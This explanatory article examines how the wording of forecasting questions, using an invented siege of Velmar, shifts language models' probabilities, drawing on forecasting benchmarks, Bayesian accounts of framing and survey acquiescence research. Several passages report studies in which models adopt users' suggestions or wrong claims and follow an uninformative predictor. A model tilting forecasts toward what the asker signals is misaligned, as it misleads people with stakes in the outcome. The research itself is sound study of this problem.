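# How question framing steers language model forecasts on contested geopolitical outcomes

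## What a model's forecast is and the ways a question can be slanted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make forecasts. A forecast is a probability between 0 and 1 that a stated event will happen by a stated date, such as a besieged city falling by the end of June. A well-made forecast question has resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the answer is yes or no. Framing is the question's wording, premises and emphasis, which the asker can change while keeping the same rules. Pollsters have long known that framing can change people's answers. If it also changes a model's forecasts, the problem is worst for wars and territorial disputes, where the people asking often hope for a particular answer.

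### From a question to a probability

The simplest way to get a forecast from a model is to send it only the question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) did this with 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) used a slightly fuller prompt. It turned each question into a statement ("The US government will shut down on Monday"), gave a reference date, and told the model to rely on its training knowledge, think briefly, and give the probability that the statement is true on the last line. The rewording itself might change the forecast if the model tends to agree with statements.

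Most serious set-ups add news and written reasoning. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments between bots and people, publishes the prompt behind its own bots. The model gets the question, some background, the resolution criteria, a news summary and the date. Before it answers, it must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, a scenario that ends in no, and one that ends in yes. Metaculus also reminds the model that the world mostly changes slowly. This reminder itself pushes the forecast toward the status quo, whichever side the asker favours.

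Agents can do their own searching. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several agents research a question separately and a supervising agent looks up the points they disagree on. A statistical step then moves the combined probability away from 0.5, because language models hedge. According to the paper, a model may answer 0.6 when the true probability is about 0.85.

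Once the outcomes are known, researchers usually compute the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over questions. A lower score is better. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to a ceasefire holding until March, 0.2 to a port reopening and 0.6 to a border crossing closing. The ceasefire holds, the port stays shut and the crossing stays open. The squared errors are (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, which average 0.163. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Some leaderboards convert the Brier score to a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), which is 59.6 for this model and 50 for the forecaster who always answers 0.5.

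The same formula shows how much a slant worsens the score. If an event has true probability p and the model answers f, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². No forecaster can remove the first term. The second is the penalty for the gap between f and p, so wording that shifts an otherwise correct forecast by 0.10 adds only 0.01 to the expected score, and a shift of 0.20 adds 0.04. For comparison, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) found in *ForecastGym* that switching the search service behind a model's evidence changed its score by up to 0.043. Any reader would notice a shift from 0.40 to 0.50, but it would hardly show in leaderboard scores.

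The answer format can also introduce errors. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked for a yes or no plus a confidence between 0 and 1. Without news, GPT-4.1 got 88% of their geopolitical questions right but still had a Brier score of 0.40. If every number had been on the same side of 0.5 as its yes-or-no answer, the score could not have exceeded 0.34 (at most 0.25 for each of the 88% it got right and at most 1 for each of the 12% it got wrong). Some of the numbers probably expressed confidence in "no" but were scored as probabilities of "yes". Asking only for the probability of the stated event avoids this.

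### How good the forecasts are in late 2026

The best systems now forecast about as well as the best people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The top system, from Cassi AI, did not differ significantly from them (p = 0.41). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a tournament with a new human baseline, in which ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. These are mostly specialised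 systems, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the parity claim. The human scores on ForecastBench date from a single round in July 2024, and few of the questions resemble the novel geopolitical problems that clients bring. The reply also raises the possibility that models copy market prices, since ForecastBench includes a price in many prompts and one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines this concern. Although the price in the prompts is already ten days old when the forecasts are due, 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for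 the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71. Relying on a market price is reasonable, but the result shows how much a single figure in the prompt can affect a forecast.

Studies that compare models directly with prediction markets disagree. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested agents built on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and six other models. On the 54 questions with a Polymarket price, the leading agents matched the market when they could search, but every model trailed it without search. Tao and colleagues gave their models frozen search results from a fixed set of queries and found that all of them trailed the market. Search effort probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues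 allowed agents up to 100 tool calls per question, and the models that read more pages gained more.

Chat models forecast much less accurately with search switched off. In the study by Li and colleagues, four Claude models from the 4.1 to 4.6 generations scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for a constant forecast at the base rate (the share of all questions that ended in yes). Forecasts this weak may be easy to shift by rewording the question. But a less accurate forecast isn't necessarily less stable, and none of these benchmarks tested a model on several slanted versions of the same question.

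### One question in seven wordings

In an invented war, the Eastern army is besieging a city called Velmar. A forecasting question about the siege resolves to yes if a named mapping group shows every district of the city under the army's control at midnight on 30 June 2027, and to no otherwise.

| Slant | Wording | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | Will the Eastern army control Velmar on 30 June 2027? | Nothing |
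| Reversed polarity | Will the Eastern army not be in control of Velmar on 30 June 2027? | Nothing |
| Leading tag | The Eastern army will control Velmar on 30 June 2027, right? | A hint of the expected answer |
| Presupposed premise | Now that Velmar's defence is collapsing, will the Eastern army control the city on 30 June 2027? | A claim about the war, put as settled |
| User's own view | I'm convinced Velmar is lost. Will the Eastern army control it on 30 June 2027? | A claim about what the asker believes |
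| Quoted expert figure | A retired general puts the chance at 80%. Will the Eastern army control Velmar on 30 June 2027? | A claim about someone else's judgement |
| One-sided news extract | "Eastern troops entered two northern suburbs on Monday." Will the Eastern army control Velmar on 30 June 2027? | A report that the asker selected |

The neutral, reversed and tagged wordings are equivalent questions about the same event, and none adds information about the war, so the forecasts should agree once the reversed one is subtracted from 1. The tag reveals what the asker expects but includes no reason for that expectation.

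The other four wordings add a claim, and whether it justifies a different forecast depends on whether it is true and new to the model. The presupposed premise is awkward because a plain yes or no leaves it unchallenged. To dispute the collapse, the model has to do more than answer the question. The news extract can be accurate in every word and still slant the question through what the asker left out, such as the defenders retaking a third suburb the same day.

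It is safest to write a reversed question from the resolution criteria, so that exactly one of the two questions resolves yes. "Will the defenders still hold Velmar?" is not the exact opposite of the neutral wording, because both questions could resolve no. If each side has half the districts on 30 June, the army does not control the city and the defenders do not hold it either. "Fail to control" is closer to an exact reversal, but it suggests an attempt that fell short.

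### Complement gap, premise shift and noise floor

The complement gap measures whether a model's answers to a question and its reversal fit together. Write F(P) for the forecast of an event and F(not P) for the forecast of its opposite. The gap is

F(P) + F(not P) − 1,

and it is zero if the two answers agree. Suppose the model gives 0.42 to the army controlling Velmar and 0.66 to the army not controlling it. The gap is 0.42 + 0.66 − 1 = 0.08. A positive gap means that the model gives too much to whichever statement the asker puts, which is what acquiescence, a tendency to agree regardless of content, would produce. A negative gap means the reverse. A gap of zero does not make the forecast good: a model that hedges evenly could answer 0.6 and 0.4 where the true probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15, and pass.

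The premise shift is the forecast on a question that contains a premise minus the forecast on the neutral question. If the model answers 0.57 to the wording about the collapsing defence and 0.42 to the neutral wording, the shift is +0.15. Researchers can compute both measures on the day they ask the questions, because neither depends on the outcome.

Both measures mean little without the noise floor, which is how much the forecast varies when someone asks the identical question again. Alur and colleagues found single runs unstable, because an agent may miss a key piece of information, fix on a wrong base rate or produce the occasional outlier. If repeated answers to the neutral Velmar question have a standard deviation of 0.04, and answers to the other wordings vary equally, then the difference between two single answers has a standard deviation of 0.04 × √2, or about 0.057, and so does the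 complement gap. Chance alone would produce a gap of 0.08 or larger, in either direction, about one time in six, and a shift of 0.15 or larger less than one time in a hundred. If the researcher asks each wording ten times and averages the answers, the standard deviation falls to about 0.018, and a gap of 0.08 becomes hard to attribute to chance.

Live search raises the noise floor because the model may read different pages on each run. Tao and colleagues removed this source of variation by freezing the evidence. Karkar and Chopra set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. Repeated answers then barely vary, so the noise floor looks low, but a trivial rewording can still produce a different answer that is just as stable across repeats. At temperature zero, a few harmless paraphrases therefore measure the noise more fairly than exact repeats do.

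### Why contested geopolitical questions are exposed

Models are not obviously bad at forecasting geopolitics, but the samples are too small to settle much. When Karkar and Chopra tested GPT-5 without news, it picked the right side of 84% of the geopolitical questions, against 52% to 68% in the other categories. Each category had only 25 questions, though, and a model can do well on geopolitical ones by betting that nothing much will happen. On the 34 geopolitical questions used by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229.

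How much a question's wording can slant a forecast depends largely on the past cases available. A forecast of an interest-rate decision can start from a long series of earlier decisions. For a siege there are few comparable cases and no agreed list of them, so the forecaster must decide which earlier sieges count. A premise such as "now that the defence is collapsing" can determine that choice from the start.

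Correcting a forecast also takes time. Wang and colleagues note that feedback on live questions often takes weeks or months, and Tao and colleagues limited their benchmark to questions that close within 14 days. Someone who asks how a war will stand in two years can't check the answer against the outcome until then.

Accounts of the same events can also conflict. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock found respected geopolitical analysts in fundamental disagreement about how the cold war was going, as well as how it would end. Models that read the news inherit such disagreements and resolve them imperfectly. Wang and colleagues caught agents preferring unofficial reports to newer official statements. Karkar and Chopra describe a model that correctly answered no, with confidence 0.85, when they asked whether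 US tariffs on China would pass 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines that called such a rise likely, it switched to yes. Benchmarks contain few of the worst cases because their builders screen them out. Tao and colleagues exclude disputed or ambiguous outcomes, and Wang and colleagues drop any question whose outcome they cannot establish. The published accuracy figures therefore come mostly from questions with clearer outcomes.

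Finally, many people who ask for forecasts have a stake in the outcome. The asker may be a resident deciding whether to leave Velmar, an official who has defended the policy of holding it, or a trader who owns contracts that pay out if it falls. Each knows which answer they would welcome and can easily word the question to favor it. Two traders on opposite sides of the Velmar contract could ask the same model about the same event in different words, and each get a forecast that supports their position.

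## When a forecast should change with the wording

If two traders with opposite stakes in Velmar give a model the same evidence, only one probability is right, so a model that gives them different forecasts is wrong at least once. In 1986 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman defended description invariance, a similar rule for decisions under which equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman thought the rule so basic that theorists assume it without stating it, according to *Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie.

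### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

The usual argument for consistency is that a forecaster who has to trade at its own probabilities can be made to lose money if they are inconsistent. Suppose it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the Eastern army controls Velmar for $0.42, and a ticket that pays $1 if the army does not for $0.66. A bettor sells the forecaster one of each and collects $1.08. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor owes $1 and keeps $0.08 whoever holds the city. If the two prices came to less than $1, the bettor would buy both tickets instead. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that puts both main US parties at 60% to win the same presidential election, and uses the guaranteed profit to score how inconsistent a model is.

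The bettor can exploit paraphrases in the same way. If the forecaster answers 0.42 to the neutral question and 0.57 when the question mentions a collapsing defence, the bettor buys at 0.42 and sells at 0.57. The difference doesn't show which price is wrong, and if it is within the noise floor, it shows very little.

But a bookmaker can consistently change a price after hearing news, and "now that Velmar's defence is collapsing" might be news. The bettor is certain to profit only because he can raise the price at will by rewording the question. If anyone can do that regardless of what is happening at the front, the new wording isn't evidence and the forecaster should have ignored it. If people mostly use those words when a defence really is collapsing, however, a higher forecast may be correct.

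### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie argue against description invariance, the principle that logically equivalent descriptions should lead to the same judgment. They grant that if A and B are logically equivalent, whatever follows from A also follows from B. But a listener only learns that a speaker *said* A, which is a different fact from the speaker having said B. If speakers are more likely to say A when some background condition C holds, then by Bayes' rule C is more probable after the listener hears A than after the listener hears B. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), they call two wordings information equivalent when the speaker's choice between them tells the listener nothing relevant to the decision. They argue that reacting differently to two wordings is a mistake only when the wordings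 are information equivalent.

Experiments suggest that people's choice of wording routinely conveys information beyond its literal meaning. McKenzie and Nelson found in 2003 that people were more likely to describe a medical treatment by its mortality rate when that rate was above a reference point, such as the usual rate. Other participants, who saw only the description, inferred the reference point correctly. Sher and McKenzie then had people roll a die six times and report the result. When black came up three times, 83% of those whose die had one black side reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. In another experiment, they gave participants a full glass and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and set down either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup". Participants chose the glass that had started full more often when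 asked for a half-empty one, and follow-up questionnaires showed that they had not guessed the experiment's purpose.

Wording can also leak the speaker's opinion. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, people chose whether to describe a research team to a supervisor by its success rate or its failure rate. The rate was the same for everyone, but those who had read that the team was brilliant were much more likely to mention successes than those who had read that it was incompetent. A supervisor who thinks better of a team described by its successes is therefore responding to a regularity in how people talk. For choices between a sure thing and a gamble, Sher and McKenzie say the evidence is too sparse to tell how much of the effect of wording this leakage explains.

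The newest human evidence fits their account, but it also shows a limit: people can correctly infer what a speaker assumes and still learn nothing about the world. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested sentences such as "girls are just as good as boys at math", which imply that boys set the standard. Across two experiments with 1,593 people, those who were better at working out implied meanings were more likely to think the group presented as the standard had more talent, the opposite of what carelessness would predict. Yet these readers had picked up at best a speaker's assumption, and the report they had read presented evidence that girls and boys do equally well.

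The question "Will the Eastern army fail to take Velmar?" is evidence about the asker, because it suggests that they expected the army to take it. That expectation is evidence about the siege only if it rests on information the model doesn't already have.

The existence of a question can also be evidence about its answer. People rarely ask whether a minister will resign by Friday unless the minister is in trouble. When Paleka and colleagues generated questions from news articles, most would resolve to yes, so they had a model swap in other people, places or organisations to even out the answers. This evidence can justify a higher forecast than a model would give to a randomly chosen event. It can't explain a gap between forecasts for two wordings of the same question, because someone asked both.

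### How large a shift a cue can justify

Bayes' rule also sets the size of a justified shift. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use it as their standard for models, and they count a user's stated opinion as evidence. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its opposite:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A cue's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the cue is to appear if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. Suppose a model would give Velmar's fall a probability of 0.10 without the word "collapsing", which is odds of 1 to 9, and the word has a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the odds by 2 gives 2 to 9, so the forecast should rise to 2/11, or about 0.18.

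Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 sieges like this one, the city falls in 100. Askers write "collapsing" in 60 of those 100 cases and in 270 of the 900 where the city holds. The word appears in 330 cases, and the city falls in 60 of them, or 18%. A model that raises its forecast to 0.40 is treating the word as if it had a likelihood ratio of 6. If 0.18 is right, forecasting 0.40 instead adds about 0.05 to the expected Brier score.

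How much the same cue should shift a forecast depends on the starting probability. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises a forecast of 0.10 by 0.08 but raises a forecast of 0.50 by 0.17. Researchers who compare shifts across questions therefore often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because a ratio of 2 always adds 0.69 on that scale.

The ratio also depends on what the model already knows. If an asker writes "collapsing" after reading the same headlines as the model, the word adds no information, so wording should matter less to a model with better evidence. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) partly supports this, though it tested choices rather than forecasts. Models chose between a safe option and a gamble after opening up to four information cards. Access to the cards narrowed the gap between the gain and loss wordings in most models.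 But the gap fell within the study's 10-point threshold in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit, and two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points.

### When supporters of both sides ask

A cue is much less informative when partisans write the question. If the army's supporters always write "collapsing" and the defenders' supporters never do, the word shows only which side the asker supports. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the forecast should stay at 0.10.

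Most audiences will be mixed. Suppose four in five askers are partisans of this kind, split evenly between the two sides. The rest are observers who write "collapsing" 60% of the time when the city is going to fall and 30% of the time when it isn't. The word then appears in 52% of questions when the city is going to fall and 46% when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.13, which justifies a forecast of 0.11.

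An admission that goes against the asker's hopes is much stronger evidence. If the defenders' supporters write "collapsing" 10% of the time when the city is about to fall and 1% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the forecast should rise to 0.53. However, this update requires information about which side the asker supports, and anyone can claim to support the defenders.

People seem to adjust for conflicting interests. In *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie (2018) paired 146 students as messengers and guessers. The messenger chose a wording, and the guesser tried to infer the reference point from it. When both scored for a correct guess, the messengers' wording depended on the reference point and the guessers drew the matching inference. When the messenger scored only if the guesser was wrong, both patterns disappeared, though fatigue may have contributed because the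 competitive rounds always came second. A model usually isn't given a scoring rule like this, so it has to infer what the asker wants.

### "If the road is cut" and "now that the road is cut"

Suppose nobody outside Velmar is sure whether the army has cut the last supply road. "If the army has cut the road, how likely is it to control Velmar on 30 June?" asks for a conditional probability and has different resolution criteria from the neutral question. Paleka and colleagues let conditional questions resolve as neither yes nor no, which suits a case where the condition turns out to be false. "Now that the army has cut the road, will it control Velmar on 30 June?" has the same resolution criteria as the neutral question and still asks for the unconditional probability that the army will control the city, but it presupposes that the road has been cut.

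Let the probability that the army has cut the road be 0.25. Let the probability that it takes the city be 0.70 if it has, and 0.10 if it hasn't. Then

P(Y) = 0.70 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.25.

A model that accepts the presupposition without checking answers 0.70, nearly three times the neutral forecast. The premise shift is +0.45.

Part of that shift may be justified, because the asker's claim is some evidence that the army has cut the road. If people are three times more likely to make the claim when it is true than when it is false, the probability that it is true rises from 0.25 to 0.50, and the forecast should rise to 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.40. This accounts for 0.15 of the shift, and the other 0.30 comes from treating the claim as a fact.

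Search can settle whether the army has cut the road. The model should forecast 0.70 for both wordings if it finds solid reports that the road is cut, and 0.10 for both if it finds that supplies are still getting through. Once the model has checked the premise, its forecast should not depend on whether the asker mentioned it.

### Choosing the wording by lot

If leakage explains a shift, removing the speaker's choice of wording should remove the shift. Suppose a computer picks the wording at random, including any premise, before anyone looks at the war. Each wording is then equally likely whether or not the city is going to fall, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A researcher could give a model each wording twice, once plain and once with a note explaining that the wording was chosen at random. A purely informational shift should disappear with the note. Any shift that remains above the noise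 floor needs another explanation, such as acquiescence. There does not appear to be a published test of this on forecasts, so the prediction is an inference from Sher and McKenzie's argument.

The closest experiment found that random cues had a large effect, although it measured factual answers from very small models. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B exam questions with four options, along with the pick of a predictor described as right 25% of the time. A pick with chance accuracy should have had no effect, but the share of answers that matched it rose from 49% to 85% in Qwen and to 72% in Gemma. The average shifts were 2.7 and 1.6 in log-odds, enough to move a forecast of 0.10 to 0.62 or 0.35. Answers moved toward the pick even when the predictor was described as never right. The models did move away from an option when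 a professor rejected it outright, so they may have failed to work out what the stated accuracy implied.

Larger models respond more to the source of a claim. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) gave four frontier models factual questions along with a claim that supported a wrong answer, and the models followed the claim more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. More accurate sources should have more influence, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models gave the claims the right weight. In a wider test that included correct suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. A model that hardly reacts to wording may therefore be ignoring good evidence too, so the lottery test needs a comparison note, such as one saying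 that an officer with current reports from the front chose the wording. If that note makes no difference either, the model is probably ignoring the notes.

*Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) describes Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. The number influenced their own estimates of the percentage, even though it was irrelevant to the question.

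The effect of wording on a model depends heavily on what the model already knows. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that a suggested number had no effect on the typical answer to a general-knowledge question, but that models essentially repeated the number when asked about an invented quantity. The paper notes that this may be reasonable, since the models had no other information. An invented city such as Velmar would raise the same problem in the lottery test, so researchers should use real disputes that the model has some evidence about.

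## Wording experiments on people: surveys and political forecasts

Researchers who study people routinely run split-ballot experiments, in which they divide a sample at random and give each part a different wording of the same question. Most of these experiments measured opinions, some measured beliefs about facts, and only a few collected forecasts.

### What the random split buys

If a pollster asks one newspaper's readers whether the government should send troops abroad, and another's whether it should send troops to protect civilians, a difference in the answers could come from the wording or from the readers. Assigning the wordings at random removes the second explanation, because the two groups then differ only by chance in age, politics, knowledge and any unrecorded trait.

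Chance differences between wordings shrink as the sample grows. If 500 people answer each wording and about two-thirds say yes, the difference between the two percentages has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of 6 points is barely large enough to take seriously. With 2,000 people per wording, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points. The standard error is used here in the same way as the noise floor for repeated forecasts.

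Respondents usually don't know that the wording of their question was chosen at random, so they may read meaning into it as they would in conversation. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) describes evidence that people give more weight to information that comes late in a question, because they assume that researchers put minor background first and important points later. A difference in answers between the two halves of the sample therefore shows that the wording mattered, but not that anyone reasoned badly.

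### Forbidding speeches and sending troops

In the best-known experiment, which Rugg published in 1941, some Americans were asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. Far more people would not allow the speeches than would forbid them, according to Macmillan's textbook feature *It Depends How You Ask*, even though the two answers should amount to the same thing. Rugg thought the word "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) report in *Lack of replication or generalization?* that the effect reappeared in 36 replications across ten countries and seven languages, although these used convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to recruit.

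The verb is the more likely cause of this result, since forbidding sounds like an act and not allowing sounds like declining to act. A habit of saying yes can't explain it, because people with that habit would say yes too often to both questions, and the shares of Rugg's respondents who said yes to the two questions added up to less than 1. Reversing "control the city" into "fail to control the city" could shift answers in the same way.

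In the 1970s the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser studied wording on a much larger scale. *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* provides data from more than 200 experiments in 34 surveys. In one experiment, Schuman and Presser asked whether the United States should send troops if a situation like Vietnam developed in another part of the world. Support was clearly higher among respondents who heard the question with the words "to stop a communist takeover" added.

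That phrase changes the emphasis, but it also states the troops' purpose. Someone who opposes joining foreign civil wars in general, but would make an exception to stop communism, can consistently answer no to the short version and yes to the long one. The gap in answers therefore reflects both framing and a change in the question, much as "if the army has cut the road" changed the question about Velmar.

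Schuman and Presser came closer to changing the emphasis alone when they asked whether an opponent of all churches and religion should be "allowed to speak" or "allowed the freedom to speak" in the respondent's town. In a 1974 telephone survey, 65.8% would permit the speech with the first wording and 71.7% with the second. Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 randomly sampled people in eleven countries. The effect appeared in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. They argue that the word "freedom" affects answers only where freedom is a prominent national value, which they judge from European survey data and the words of national anthems. Anthems are a questionable measure of national values, and eleven countries are too few to rule out other explanations. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a wording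 effect found in one population will hold in another.

Mader and Schoen (2013) asked Germans about sending troops to Libya. Stressing the mission's humanitarian aims raised support substantially, especially among people on the left and those who favoured an active foreign policy. Mentioning the risk of fighting made no difference.

Answers can also depend on which alternatives a question leaves out. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, a review by Kalton and Schuman (1982), found that adding a token alternative ("do you favour or oppose X?" instead of "do you favour X?") hardly changes the answers. Spelling out a real alternative ("do you favour X or Y?") often changes them a lot, perhaps because it raises a consideration that the respondent had overlooked. By the same logic, asking "Will the army control Velmar, or will a ceasefire come first?" may produce a different forecast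 from asking only whether the army will control Velmar.

Earlier questions in a survey can also change answers. In 1948, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the country, but 73% said so when first asked whether a communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters. When researchers reran this experiment in 36 samples decades later, only about a third of the samples showed a statistically significant effect, though the pooled result was clear, so a single small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

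### How often people agree with anything

Acquiescence is clearest when researchers give one group a statement and another group its opposite. Schuman and Presser did this with the claim that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. Kalton and Schuman report that 59.6% agreed with this claim, but only 43.2% disagreed with the reverse claim that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. The share blaming individuals was therefore 16.4 points higher when respondents could express that view by agreeing.

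Krosnick averaged the results of many such comparisons and put the usual size of the effect at about 10%.

| Comparison | Number of studies | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agree with a statement, or disagree with its opposite | 10 | 52% against 42% |
| Agree with both a statement and its reversal, or disagree with both | 7 | 22% against 10% |
| Agree with a statement, or pick the same view in a forced choice | 8 | 14% more people agree |
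| Correlation between answers to opposite statements | More than 40 | −0.22, where consistent answers would give a strongly negative figure |

The first two rows measure the same thing. If everyone either agrees or disagrees, then

share agreeing with A + share agreeing with not-A − 1 = share agreeing with both − share disagreeing with both.

The left side is the complement gap, computed from shares of people instead of probabilities. It is 0.10 in the first row (0.52 + 0.58 − 1) and 0.12 in the second (0.22 − 0.10). But a gap of 0.10 would also arise if one person in ten agreed with everything and the other nine were consistent, so a gap of that size in survey data doesn't imply that an individual's forecast will be 10 points too high.

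Even when experimenters asked no question and told people to guess which answer the experimenters had in mind, people guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree". People also get factual yes-or-no questions right more often when the correct answer is yes.

### Politeness, deference or low effort

Psychologists have mostly treated acquiescence as a personality trait, on the view that people who are generally agreeable also tend to agree with survey statements. According to Krosnick, measurements of acquiescence taken a month apart correlate at about 0.75, but the correlation falls to about 0.35 over four years. Acquiescence on one set of agree-or-disagree statements also correlates at only 0.34 with acquiescence on an unrelated set in the same sitting. A general disposition can explain part of the effect, but not most of it.

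Sociologists have suggested that respondents defer to interviewers and researchers of higher status. Some studies find more acquiescence among people of lower social status, but just as many do not.

Krosnick favors low effort as the explanation for acquiescence. Someone who hears a statement tends to look first for reasons to agree, and a tired or unmotivated person stops before looking for reasons to disagree. Someone who makes even less effort doesn't consider the statement at all and agrees out of politeness. Consistent with this explanation, acquiescence is more common among people with weaker cognitive skills, on difficult questions, when respondents are tired, and in telephone interviews than in face-to-face ones. Contrary to it, people who care less about a topic, or hold their opinions less confidently, don't acquiesce more.

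People also answer questions about things they know almost nothing about. In two of Schuman and Presser's experiments, about 30% gave an opinion on proposed laws that hardly anyone would have heard of. Offering "no opinion" as an answer cut this to 10% or less. These respondents had little to go on except the question, roughly like a chat model forecasting an obscure siege without search.

### Political facts, probabilities and careless respondents

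In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2022) asked 53 questions about politics and public affairs across six surveys in the United States and China. Each question had an original and a reversed version, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". On all but one question, more people appeared to hold the belief when they could express it by agreeing. The largest gap was 43 points, among Chinese respondents asked whether Barack Obama was born in the United States. On the 35 questions with an unambiguous reversal, the effect averaged 8.9 points, close to Krosnick's figure.

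The exception was the claim that US officials planned the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the American survey, the reversed version said that officials had tried to prevent the attacks and had not wanted a war in the Middle East. Respondents could reject that version without believing in a plot, which may be why the gap was in the opposite direction. Such extra content makes a reversal easier to reject and so hides acquiescence. It would also explain why the questions with ambiguous reversals showed a smaller average effect, of 7.3 points.

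Some of the surveys asked for probabilities. In 2016, 794 Americans rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that statements were true, for example that the US economy had added more (or fewer) than 45,000 jobs that May. They could earn ten cents a round under a rule that made honest answers the most likely to win. Acquiescence persisted with and without payment. The questions were about past facts, not forecasts, but the result suggests that asking for a number isn't enough to remove the effect.

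The evidence on who acquiesces is less clear. The original article reported more acquiescence among less educated people, in line with earlier research. In a later correction, Hill and Roberts (2025) explained that the survey company had entered −3105 as the education level of 14 respondents with missing data. The paper's main results did not change, but without those 14 people the education pattern reversed, and more educated people seemed to acquiesce more.

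*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* then traced the reversed pattern to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. In new surveys, the average effect was about 12 points on the platform that had supplied the original American sample, but about 5 points on a better-vetted panel, where education made no difference. Filtering with attention checks did not fully solve the problem. These results fit the low-effort account. They also mean that the "usual size" of acquiescence depends partly on how carefully the people in a particular sample read.

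### Forced choice, specific answers and balanced keying

The remedies for acquiescence are well known, although political scientists often overlook the problem, according to *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity*. The simplest is a forced choice: "Which is more to blame for crime, individuals or social conditions?" Neither answer counts as agreeing. The order of the options can still matter. People who read a list tend to favour the early options, while people who hear it usually favour the late ones, so researchers should randomise the order.

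Item-specific answers name the quantity of interest. For example, a survey asks people whether their health is excellent, good, fair or poor, rather than whether they agree that it is excellent. A forecasting question becomes item-specific when "Do you agree that the army will control Velmar?" is replaced with "What is the probability that the army controls Velmar on 30 June?", although the new question still names only one of the two outcomes.

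Balanced keying is meant to cancel out people's tendency to agree with statements, rather than prevent it. Researchers pose a statement and its reverse and score both on one axis, so that equal agreement with both has no net effect. They developed the method because of problems with attitude scales, including a well-known scale of authoritarian attitudes on which agreeing with a statement always counted as authoritarian. *The American Voter*, a 1960 book on US elections, showed that less educated people appeared more authoritarian on that scale only because they agreed more with statements of any kind.

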